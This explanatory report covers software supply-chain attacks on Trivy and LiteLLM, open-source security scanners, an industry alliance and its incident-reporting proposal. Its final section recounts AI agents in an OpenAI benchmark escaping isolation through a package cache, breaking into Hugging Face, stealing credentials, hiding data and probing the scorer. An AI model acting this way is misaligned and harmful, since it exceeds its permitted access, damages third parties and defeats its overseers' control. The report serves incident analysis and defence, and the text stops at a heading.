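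The stolen credentials stayed useful for much longer. Trend Micro lists a malicious release of another Python package, from the communications company Telnyx, on 27 March, and reports that a ransomware group began publishing victims' data in April. The group had apparently obtained the data with credentials that TeamPCP had stolen. On 2 April, Checkmarx (2026) wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its data, but a later timeline from Checkmarx (2026) dates the theft of data from its repositories to 30 March. On 22 April, attackers used credentials left in a cache to publish more malicious Checkmarx tools, and on 9 May they published an altered plugin for the build system Jenkins. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two alleged members of TeamPCP.

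### What users had to do

All three projects told affected users to replace every secret that the compromised job or computer could reach. Aqua Security applied this to anyone who might have run a bad version, which is sensible because the scan results looked normal and users had no way to rule it out. Trivy's experience also shows that the old secrets have to stop working before an attacker can use them to collect the new ones.

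Users could look for traces of the attack in their pipeline logs from the days it took place. They could also search their GitHub accounts for an unexpected public repository with a name beginning `tpcp-docs`. The malware created this repository only if it couldn't send stolen data directly to the attackers, so data may have been stolen even if no such repository exists.

Checkmarx warns that its code scans cannot detect whether the attack affected a customer, because the malicious code ran in the pipeline or the editor and left no flaw in the customer's source code.

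LiteLLM advises users to check their version with `pip show litellm`, which could have made things worse. Version 1.82.8 included a Python startup file, `litellm_init.pth`, so running pip on an infected machine would have run the malware again. LiteLLM also suggests searching the package folder for that file, which is safer. The search won't detect version 1.82.7, which didn't include the file, but users can read the version from the name of the package's metadata folder without starting Python.

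### Fixed versions and digests

A digest is a file's hash, and a commit hash similarly identifies a saved state of a project's code. The attackers moved Trivy's tags to different code, which nobody can do with a commit hash. Pipelines that named a recent `trivy-action` commit by its full hash kept running the code their owners had chosen.

A matching digest proves that the file is the same one the user recorded earlier, but not that the file was safe at that point. For example, a developer who recorded the digest of Trivy 0.69.4 on the evening of 19 March would have pinned a malicious file.

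A pinned version may also fetch other code that isn't pinned. Commits of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 refer to `setup-trivy` by its tag, so people who had pinned one of those commits got a safe copy of `trivy-action` but a malicious copy of `setup-trivy`. LiteLLM's official Docker image avoided the March attack because its dependencies were also pinned to specific versions.

GitHub can also lock a release so that nobody can change it. According to the Trivy advisory on GitHub, this feature protected 0.35.0, the only tag the attackers didn't move. Aqua Security's explanation is that the attackers had built their altered code on top of 0.35.0 and would have drawn attention by moving it. The lock also made recovery harder. GitHub treated the malicious tags as locked releases and displayed an "Immutable" badge beside them, and the Trivy team couldn't reuse the names after deleting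 them. The team had to republish the old versions with a "v" in front of the number.

A waiting period for new releases would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4 and both LiteLLM versions. It would not have helped against the moved tags, because their version numbers were months or years old.

### Malicious releases with valid signatures

A signature shows that someone with access to a particular key or account approved the file. Provenance also records which build process made the file and from which source. Both work well for detecting a file that came from somewhere else, such as the two LiteLLM versions that attackers uploaded directly to PyPI in March.

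Provenance records only work if users reject files that lack them. Trail of Bits' *A peek into build provenance for Homebrew* (2024) describes this problem in Homebrew, a package manager mainly for Macs. Many of its older packages had no provenance records. If Homebrew had checked provenance only where it existed, an attacker could have removed the record from a tampered package and still passed the check. Rebuilding all the old packages was impractical, so Trail of Bits created separate signed records for them.

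After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted much of the standard advice. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated security scans, a separate repository for releases, signed Docker images, and Trusted Publishing. Under Trusted Publishing, PyPI gives a short-lived token to one approved build process, so no developer needs to hold a permanent one. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, claims in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that an attacker who hijacks a developer's account can't publish a malicious package under this arrangement.

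In October 2026, attackers used hijacked developer accounts to publish a malicious LiteLLM package. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file and noted that it needed to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The attacker then used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

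The release repository had strict approval rules, which blocked the attacker's first attempt to change it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch those rules off and made the repository build from malicious code stored elsewhere. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

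LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and stayed on PyPI until 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for another hour because the people with access to them were asleep. Martin cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads and reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

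A signature check would have passed, just as a provenance check would have passed for the malicious TanStack releases in May. These checks identify the build process that made a release, and in both cases the attacker controlled that process.

Since November, LiteLLM's pipeline has signed each release by authenticating to a signing service instead of using a stored key. An attacker can no longer steal that key and use it elsewhere, but one who controls the pipeline can still get a valid signature.

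A signature's date can help users judge a release once they know when an attack happened. The Trivy advisory tells users of version 0.69.2 to confirm that its signature dates from 1 March, before the attack on 19 March. The date matters because the advisory's list of malicious files includes a signature for the 0.69.4 image, which suggests that Trivy's pipeline signed it. But the attackers had been inside Trivy's systems since late February, so the 1 March date is reassuring only if the maintainers are right that nobody had tampered with a release by then.

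### Comparing a release with its source

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Outsiders can then rebuild a release and compare digests. If the digests differ, something other than the published source went into the release.

This would have exposed Trivy 0.69.4. The malicious code was never in the main branch of the project, because the build process downloaded it from elsewhere. People who compiled Trivy from source were unaffected, including those who installed it through Homebrew's official listing. The other cases were similar:

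| Malicious release | How attackers published it | Signed, or with provenance? | Different from the official source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | through the project's release process | apparently | yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | by direct upload | no | yes |
| TanStack, 84 versions | through the release process, using altered cached files | yes | yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | through the release process, using another repository | yes | almost certainly |

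After the March attack, LiteLLM manually compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching commits and published their digests. Such a comparison is easier for a Python package, which is mostly readable source code, than for a compiled program.

The comparison has to start from the right source. If someone had rebuilt LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the repository the pipeline used, the result might have matched the release, because that repository belonged to the attacker. A match also doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so malicious code that has been accepted into the project will pass. The comparison also has to happen before people install the release, and in March there was very little time for that.

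### Limiting what a tampered scanner can reach

Since any of these checks can fail, a company should also assume its scanner will someday be malicious and restrict what it can do. The operating system can enforce the read-only rule that the scanner is supposed to follow. For example, a team can run the scanner in a container with read-only access to one project and no access to the developer's home directory. A tampered copy could still read that project, including any passwords in it, but it couldn't change the code or leave a program behind on the laptop.

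Running the scanner without network access makes it much harder for malware to send out what the scanner reads. Blocking only unfamiliar addresses protects less, because the Trivy malware could fall back on GitHub, which most build machines have to reach. Trivy needs fresh vulnerability data, but a separate job can download it first and pass it to the scanner as a file.

The scanner should also run separately from the credentials that publish software. LiteLLM's original pipeline did not keep the two apart. Aqua Security's commercial product, by contrast, has its own repositories, build systems and credentials, and adopts changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. The malicious Trivy release never reached it. LiteLLM had separated its scans from its releases by October, but the owner's token could override the separation, and LiteLLM had given that token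 to an experimental system for agents. A company that separates its systems therefore has to make sure that routine automation does not use accounts that can undo the separation.

### Deploying Bumblebee

Bumblebee is a single program that uses only Go's standard library, as TestingCatalog's *Perplexity open sources Bumblebee security scanner* notes. It has no third-party libraries for an attacker to hijack, which removes the route that the TanStack worm used to reach many projects. This doesn't protect against an attacker taking over Perplexity's repository or release process, as happened with Trivy's.

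Perplexity's README gives one command that installs the newest version and another that installs a chosen version. A company that scripted the first command to run before every scan would repeat LiteLLM's mistake with Trivy. The second is safer, partly because Go normally checks downloaded code against a public log of digests and rejects a version that has changed since it was first logged. This check doesn't detect a version that was malicious from the start.

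Anyone who builds Bumblebee from source has to trust the Go compiler, which could in principle add code that isn't in the source, and the standard library that comes with it. Someone who downloads the finished program relies on Perplexity's compiler and build machine instead. If two people build the same version on separate machines and get identical files, they can rule out tampering that affected only one machine, but not a bad compiler that both downloaded.

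*Perplexity's Bumblebee*, by alphasignalai, gives instructions for downloading the scanner and its list of checksums from the same GitHub release. Comparing the two will catch a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the scanner can probably replace the checksums as well. A company can do better by reviewing one version, recording its digest somewhere else, and sending that exact file to every laptop. A different program should check the digest before each scan, since a tampered scanner can't be relied on to check itself.

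That leaves the exposure catalogue, which contains only data, so a tampered Catalogue can't run code unless Bumblebee has a bug in how it reads the file. But an attacker who deleted one entry could make every infected laptop look clean. Perplexity keeps its catalogues in the same repository as the program, so a single break-in could affect both.

The two also need different update schedules. The catalogue is most valuable in the first hours of an attack, while a new version of the program can usually wait a few weeks for someone to review it. A company can therefore update the catalogue every day without changing the program. It should compare each new catalogue with the previous one before sending it out, and find out why any entry has disappeared.

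## Why security tools are made open source after incidents

In December 2020, investigators found that attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had installed one of those updates. The attackers then broke into only a small number of them, including several US government departments, but every customer had to find out whether it had been breached.

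Within two weeks, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a free script called Sparrow. It searched the audit logs of an organisation's Microsoft cloud accounts for signs of the intruders, such as applications with suspicious permissions. In March 2021 CISA added CHIRP, which looked for traces of the attack on Windows computers. Microsoft was concerned that someone might have put code like the Orion backdoor into its own products, so it searched for such code with queries it wrote for CodeQL, a tool that searches source code by its structure. In February 2021 it published the queries so that other software companies could run them. It warned that the queries might match harmless code and that the attackers could write their next backdoor differently.

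### The same check at thousands of companies

Perplexity released Bumblebee on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. The company said it did so because every security team needs to know right away whether its machines are exposed when someone reports a new threat. Perplexity had already built the scanner for its own use, so publishing it took little extra work.

Publishing a scanner could save other companies a lot of work. If 500 companies each spent eight hours writing a script to search for the TanStack packages, they would spend 4,000 hours on nearly identical work. Some of the scripts would have mistakes, such as skipping a type of lockfile, and each company would have to find its own. When a shared scanner has such a mistake, one person can report it and everyone gets the correction, although until then every company using the scanner can miss the same packages.

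Attackers can also test their malware against public tools before releasing it. How much this helps them depends on what the tool looks for. The malicious `mistralai` release was already on people's machines by the time anyone could add it to a catalogue, and the attackers couldn't change the version number of those installed copies. Sparrow had a similar advantage because it searched records of what the intruders had already done.

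GuardDog's rules are easier to evade, since they look for suspicious features in packages that nobody has reported yet. An attacker can run GuardDog privately and keep rewriting a package until it passes. Secret rules would slow this down, but attackers can often get commercial scanners too. A sensible compromise is to use the public rules and add a few private ones.

Open-source software can also help attackers more directly. *How an autonomous AI hacking agent ran 277 tasks on its own* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that an attacker used an open-source agent framework to probe Perplexity's systems for two weeks in late 2026, without success.

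### Who reads the code

A company that installs Bumblebee gives it access to much of a developer's disk. Because the code is public, the company can check what the scanner does with that access before installing it. alphasignalai reports that Bumblebee makes no network calls during a scan, skips `.env` files (where developers often keep passwords), and shortens the web address of a remote MCP server to the part that identifies the host, which removes any key in the rest of the address. The company could also run the repository's 161 test functions itself.

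Most users won't read the source code, but they can still benefit if one competent person reads it and publishes the results, provided they run the same code that person read. In the Trivy attack, users ran a release containing malicious code that was not in the project's main branch, so a careful reader of that branch would not have found it.

AI models have eased the shortage of readers. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that monthly security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, rose from about nine to roughly 70. In January, the developer of curl, a data transfer tool, ended its paid bug-reporting program because so many reports were poor. Since the spring, according to the Open Source Security Foundation, more of the reports have described real flaws.

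Maintainers still have to deal with the flaws people report. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the private list for reporting flaws in its kernel was "almost entirely unmanageable". People using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. So public code may now get plenty of readers, while its maintainers have too little time to act on what those readers find.

### Keeping a free tool up to date

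Maintenance matters especially for Bumblebee because its findings are only as current as its catalogue. In principle, whoever first analyses a hijacked package, even an outsider, can propose an entry, and every company that downloads the updated catalogue can then search for that package. This works only if the reviewer responds quickly.

Bumblebee shows some signs of activity. Cankurt writes that the community keeps the catalogues current through pull requests, and found that the project had 4,800 stars on GitHub by July 2026. Stars show that people noticed the project, but not that they use it or contribute to it. The latest release at that time was from June. A gap of about a month isn't worrying in a small program whose catalogues can change without a new release, but a recent release doesn't show that anyone will be maintaining Bumblebee in two years.

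Two figures would be more informative:

- the share of catalogue entries that people outside Perplexity proposed
- the time between the first public advisory about an attack and the matching catalogue entry

Nobody appears to have published either figure, although a project's public history should contain most of the data needed to calculate them. The second figure should include only attacks after 22 May, because no outside company could have used Bumblebee during the TanStack attack. Even a one-night delay can matter, because attackers may start using stolen credentials within hours.

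If Perplexity stops maintaining Bumblebee, others can take over, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone change the program and distribute the result, including commercially. But a company that switched to Phantom's public copy of the repository might have to handle updates itself, because Phantom has published no releases from it. Companies can reduce this risk by learning to write their own catalogue entries before they need to.

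### Keeping data inside the company

A security investigation often involves material that a company doesn't want to send elsewhere, such as passwords, customers' names and details of its internal systems. A tool or model that runs on the company's own machines keeps this material in-house. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed its logs with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure because hosted models had refused the work. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses this case to argue that defenders who can't run advanced AI themselves will be held back when speed matters most.

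Public code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control. A commercial program can run entirely on a customer's machine, while Snyk's Agent Scan does part of its analysis on Snyk's servers even though the code that runs on the laptop is public. Public code does make it easier to check where the data goes. To run a model on its own machines, a company also needs access to the weights.

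### Free tools as advertising

Publishing a security tool also brings a company attention, and people are most likely to look for one after an incident. Perplexity said in its launch announcement, quoted by TestingCatalog, that Bumblebee could trigger deeper scans in response to new risks if users connected it to Computer, the company's AI agent. StepSecurity likewise gives away its local scanner and charges for the dashboard that collects the results.

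A commercial motive doesn't make a tool less useful, and it may give the company that releases it a reason to keep maintaining it. The motive is a bigger problem if the free part does little without the paid part. Bumblebee works without Computer, and its catalogues are public. A company with a few hundred laptops would need its own system to collect the results, but could build one with ordinary software.

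Perplexity has continued to publish security tools. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Numbat, which records and can block the activity of AI agents on people's computers. In October, Perplexity made its sandbox for AI agents open source, according to Albergotti's *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (2026). These releases suggest that Bumblebee was more than a one-off response to the TanStack attack, though each new tool needs engineers to maintain it.

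### Code, rules, weights and free access

Companies use the word "open" for several arrangements, which give users different things:

| What the company provides | What users can do | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| open code | read, build and change the program | a closed service that the program depends on |
| open rules or catalogues | see what the scanner looks for and add to it | someone to keep them current |
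| open weights | run the model on their own machines and adapt it | the training data, and a way to rule out hidden behaviour |
| free access | use the tool without paying | any assurance that the offer will last |

OpenAI's Codex Security scans source code for vulnerabilities, checks whether they are real and suggests fixes. In July 2026, OpenAI published the command-line program that developers use to run it. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as of 29 July, only approved customers in a limited beta could use the scanner itself. Everyone else could read the code that connects to the scanner but couldn't scan anything with it. The release still had commercial value because it brought security scanning to a coding tool with five million weekly users and competed with Anthropic's Claude Security.

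By contrast, Anthropic keeps the models behind its OSS Scanner, announced on 8 October 2026, and runs the scans itself, but gives accepted open-source projects the results for free. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), a maintainer applies through a pull request with the project's address, a contact, and instructions for building a test environment. Anthropic's agent then examines the project in that environment without internet access. A day after the announcement, the repository had 116 pull requests, though that figure doesn't show how many projects Anthropic had accepted.

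The reports go straight to maintainers, with no human review at Anthropic. This addresses a real backlog. By 2 October, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software and reported a little over 6,000 of them. It also gives maintainers more to check. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a test in which professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version:

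| Testers' assessment | Findings |
|---|---|
| met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 |
| real, but already known or a duplicate | 11 |
| invalid | 1 |

One invalid finding in 97 is a very good result, but the test covered only findings the scanner had rated high or critical, and it didn't measure how many vulnerabilities the scanner missed. Anthropic acknowledges that reports can exaggerate a flaw's severity or misunderstand what a project is meant to protect against.

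The service is for established projects whose maintainers can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This limit is reasonable, since more reports would do little for a volunteer who hasn't read the earlier ones, but it excludes many of the small packages in a typical lockfile. Anthropic sets no deadline for fixing a finding that nobody has confirmed. If Anthropic later confirms one, it may publish the flaw 90 days after telling the maintainers.

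Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI models and specialized agents that look for bugs, debate whether they are real, and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Its availability is less clear, because NVIDIA's July announcement of the Open Secure AI Alliance includes MDASH among members' contributions to an open set of defences but gives no licence or instructions for getting it. NVIDIA's longer August list names four other Microsoft tools as open source but leaves out MDASH. Companies should check with Microsoft what they can use before planning around MDASH.

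| Tool | Program's code | What produces the findings | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | public | exact matching against public or private catalogues | anyone with macOS or Linux |
| Codex Security | command-line program public | OpenAI's closed scanner | approved customers, as of July 2026 |
| OSS Scanner | Anthropic runs the scanner | Anthropic's closed models | accepted open-source projects, free of charge |
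| MDASH | unclear | several AI models | unclear |

Bumblebee looks for releases already reported as compromised, while the other three tools search source code for new flaws, so it doesn't compete directly with them. This difference partly explains why Bumblebee was easier to release as open source. A program that looks up version numbers is of little use to an attacker, but a scanner that can find and prove new vulnerabilities could help one considerably.

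### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting software and AI agents. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, listed 37 organisations at the launch, including itself, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. They include several companies whose scanners or incidents appear in earlier sections, such as Checkmarx, Snyk, JFrog, Datadog, Mistral and Perplexity.

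The alliance also wants governments to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it opposes blanket restrictions on the most capable open models. Its members don't reject closed models, which many of them sell or use. NVIDIA argues that defenders need both open and closed models.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is now a Linux Foundation project, which should make it less dependent on NVIDIA. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites companies, researchers and governments to join but doesn't set out voting rules. The alliance is one of several similar efforts, and Poireault counts at least five projects announced within about two months to help open-source maintainers cope with AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Red Hat and IBM, for example, belong to the alliance and also run their own project, Lightwell, which supplies signed patches.

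By August, the members' contributions made a long list:

- NVIDIA published NOOA, a research framework that makes it easier to test and trace what agents do. It also offers agent skills that it has scanned and signed.
- Uber released parts of the system it uses to monitor its own agents, which handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.
- Capital One released VulnHunter, an agent-based tool for finding flaws in code.
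- Mistral released the weights of Shieldstral, a model that classifies unsafe content.
- Hugging Face offered safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, so that an independent organisation could look after the format.

It is hard to know how much of this the alliance caused. Some of the listed tools are years older than the alliance, including safetensors (2022) and Microsoft's PyRIT (2024), which tests AI systems for weaknesses. Other contributions aren't tools, such as the insights from Akamai's research reports. The list is a useful directory, but a better measure of the alliance would be what members build together and whether people outside it use the results.

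### Reporting incidents through SAFE

The members' clearest joint product so far is a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), published on 4 August. SAFE would collect confidential reports of security incidents involving AI agents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version. They propose that SAFE be governed independently, so that no single company controls the findings, and that it use the same process for open and closed systems.

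Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report incidents such as an agent getting into someone else's system without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live system after its operator suspects it isn't allowed to. Members would also report some near misses.

Suppose a company is testing an agent on a copy of a website, and on Monday 5 October the agent gets into the real site, which belongs to someone else. If the deadlines run from that day, the company would have to:

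| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| as soon as possible | tell the owner of the site |
| 9 October (four business days) | send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 4 November (30 days) | publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 3 January (90 days) | report on what it has fixed |

The company would have to report even if it or the agent believed the site was a copy. It would also have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions. That should help investigators, who otherwise might have only the company's own summary. The records may contain passwords, so access to them would need careful limits.

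The SAFE proposal is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but it lacks one of that system's main incentives. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can often avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Axios notes that SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, which is encouraging, but reporting an embarrassing failure within four business days is harder than agreeing with a draft.

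As of September 2026, the alliance's home page still described SAFE as a request for comments. There don't seem to be any published figures on incidents reported through it, so its value remains untested.

### The case for controlled access

Cawley (2026) notes in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the alliance's members at launch. Dozens of companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models a few days earlier. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, but Anthropic did not.

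Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open-weight models are harder to control because a developer can't revoke or update the weights after releasing them. If people misuse a hosted model, its provider can close their accounts or strengthen the model's safeguards. The Linux Foundation accepts that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions can be hard to trace. It still favours openness because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need equally capable models.

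NVIDIA adds, correctly, that closed weights don't stop determined attackers from finding or misusing powerful AI, but closed weights might still stop less determined attackers or delay determined ones. Red Hat points to the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and an open-weight model helped the defenders respond. The case shows that closed models can cause serious harm and that open ones can be useful in an emergency, but it can't show how many attacks would follow from releasing a more capable model's weights.

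The arguments for publishing a scanner's code also don't fully apply to models. An expert can read Bumblebee's code and work out what it will do with a file, but nobody can read a large model's weights that way, and tests for hidden backdoors are still limited. Running a model on one's own machines protects data and prevents a provider from cutting off access, which are stronger reasons to want open weights than being able to inspect them.

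Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and are preparing to sell shares to the public, while NVIDIA benefits from any model that increases demand for its chips. Hugging Face also has an interest because it runs the largest public hub for open-weight models. It belongs to the alliance, which cites Hugging Face's experience as the main example. These interests are a reason to check the two companies' claims against the details of the intrusion, but they don't make the claims wrong.

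Controlled access can still help defenders a lot. Through OSS Scanner, a project can benefit from Anthropic's strongest models without Anthropic releasing their weights. But Anthropic chooses the projects and the task, which is finding flaws in source code. In July, Hugging Face needed a model for a different task, reading the records of an attack on its own systems.

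## How Hugging Face analysed an intrusion with an open-weight model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's security staff cut off the agents' access, and the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), to work out what they had done.

Hugging Face first described the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Both companies and a group of outside researchers have since published fuller accounts, which correct the first one in several places.

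### Out of the test environment

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a short string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

The agents could still install software through an internal package cache. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents exploited flaws in this cache to reach the internet from 8 July. They also took over an application hosted by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset.

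The agents got into Hugging Face through its dataset processing. When somebody uploads a dataset, the company's servers open it automatically, for example to show the first few rows on a web page. On 11 July, the agents began uploading datasets that made these servers reveal their own files and, later that day, run the agents' code. The agents then collected more credentials and moved into other systems. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

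Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline published on 27 July, treats the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

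### What the agents reached

The accounts of the damage grew more detailed over six weeks:

| Subject | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | an agent system running an unknown model | an agent from an OpenAI test | many agents, mostly running an internal research model, some running GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Customer data | still under review | five datasets linked to security benchmarks, and records of search queries | private benchmark data, some of it copied into public datasets |
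| Hugging Face's own systems | several credentials, several groups of servers | write access to source code | code run on 41 servers, four private code repositories downloaded, credentials for the VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging |
| Public models and software | no evidence of tampering | unaffected | no altered code merged or released |

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intrusion went further than the five datasets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hugging Face, because its figure covered customers' content and the four repositories contained the company's own code.

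Accounts of what happened to that code appear to conflict. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July document, reports that a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated build job. Both could be right if Hugging Face's review looked for changes that were still there, because the pull request and its branch were gone by then. Hugging Face also found that its published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which is better evidence of what users downloaded than the state of the repository.

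### Alerts on a weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in the alerts from its monitoring systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 credits this system with exposing the break-in by connecting several signals.

According to noze, the later timeline showed that several monitoring systems had picked up signs of the attack, but their alerts were given too low a priority. Nobody connected the alerts while the agents were still spreading. The sorting system may well have found the connection eventually, but too late to keep the agents out of the other servers.

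The agents entered on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face says they moved through its systems over the weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no alert reached a responder that quickly on the day they entered. The agents gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so an alert left until Monday would have come too late to prevent that.

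### Cutting off access

On Monday 13 July, the security team cut the agents' network access. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day. The company closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised servers. It also revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and tightened the rules on what could run on its servers.

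During this work, staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the application on Modal. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it based its reconstruction on these logs. A company's own records usually show only what reached its systems, but the agents' logs also recorded the commands they issued from outside, including those from before they got in.

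### Requests that the providers blocked

The security team now had a log of more than 17,000 events, many containing data that the agents had deliberately made unreadable. The team first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

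Providers have some reason to be cautious, because an attacker who wants to improve a malicious program might also ask a model to explain it, and the provider can't easily tell who is asking. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was giving the providers feedback.

It also drew attention to an imbalance, since the attacker had no usage policy to obey while the defenders were locked out. On 16 July, Hugging Face assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its own models for the test. The imbalance was real, but the incident is not evidence that criminals can defeat hosted models' safeguards or are using open-weight models for similar attacks.

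In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets security teams use its models for defensive work. By then, Hugging Face had done its initial analysis with GLM-5.2.

Hosted models played a large part in a later investigation of the same attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI gave them free credits worth roughly $400,000 and unusually high usage limits. They were studying the messages and reasoning in those transcripts, which may be less likely to trigger safeguards than raw malicious code. Still, Hugging Face's first problem seems to have been getting permission to use a capable model rather than finding one.

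### Running GLM-5.2 in-house

Hugging Face moved the analysis to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider could block a request. It used NVIDIA's quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

Keeping the log in-house was also an advantage, because some of the credentials in it might still have worked. But Hugging Face's assurance that no attacker data left its environment can apply only to the work with GLM-5.2, because it had presumably already sent some of the data to the hosted providers in the requests they blocked.

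### Grouping 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's main evidence was the logs from the agents' outside base and its own records from the servers that process datasets. It matched entries across the two to see both the command an agent had issued and the command's effect. It also used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decode most of the concealed data.

The reconstruction contains 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600. Its daily counts, as noze reports them, are:

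| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up ways to communicate |
| 10 July | 1,135 | exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | entering Hugging Face and spreading between servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | using stolen credentials, reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

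To make that many entries easier to understand, Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. A cluster might contain three attempts at the same step. Hugging Face also published an interactive replay that arranges the clusters into nine phases and two stages, one for the route through other companies' systems and one for the intrusion itself.

A timeline like this helps responders work out which records to check and which controls were in place at each point, so small errors can lead them to check the wrong days. Hugging Face later corrected its wording about how long the attack lasted. According to Dubach, the recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half.

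Hugging Face's total of 17,600 actions includes almost 5,000 from before 11 July, when the agents had not yet entered its production systems. The total also leaves out a lot, because it covers only what one victim could see. On 16 July, Hugging Face called its evidence the full log of the attacker's actions, but the later timeline covers only the actions it could recover. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face had no access to that board.

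### Real effects and decoys

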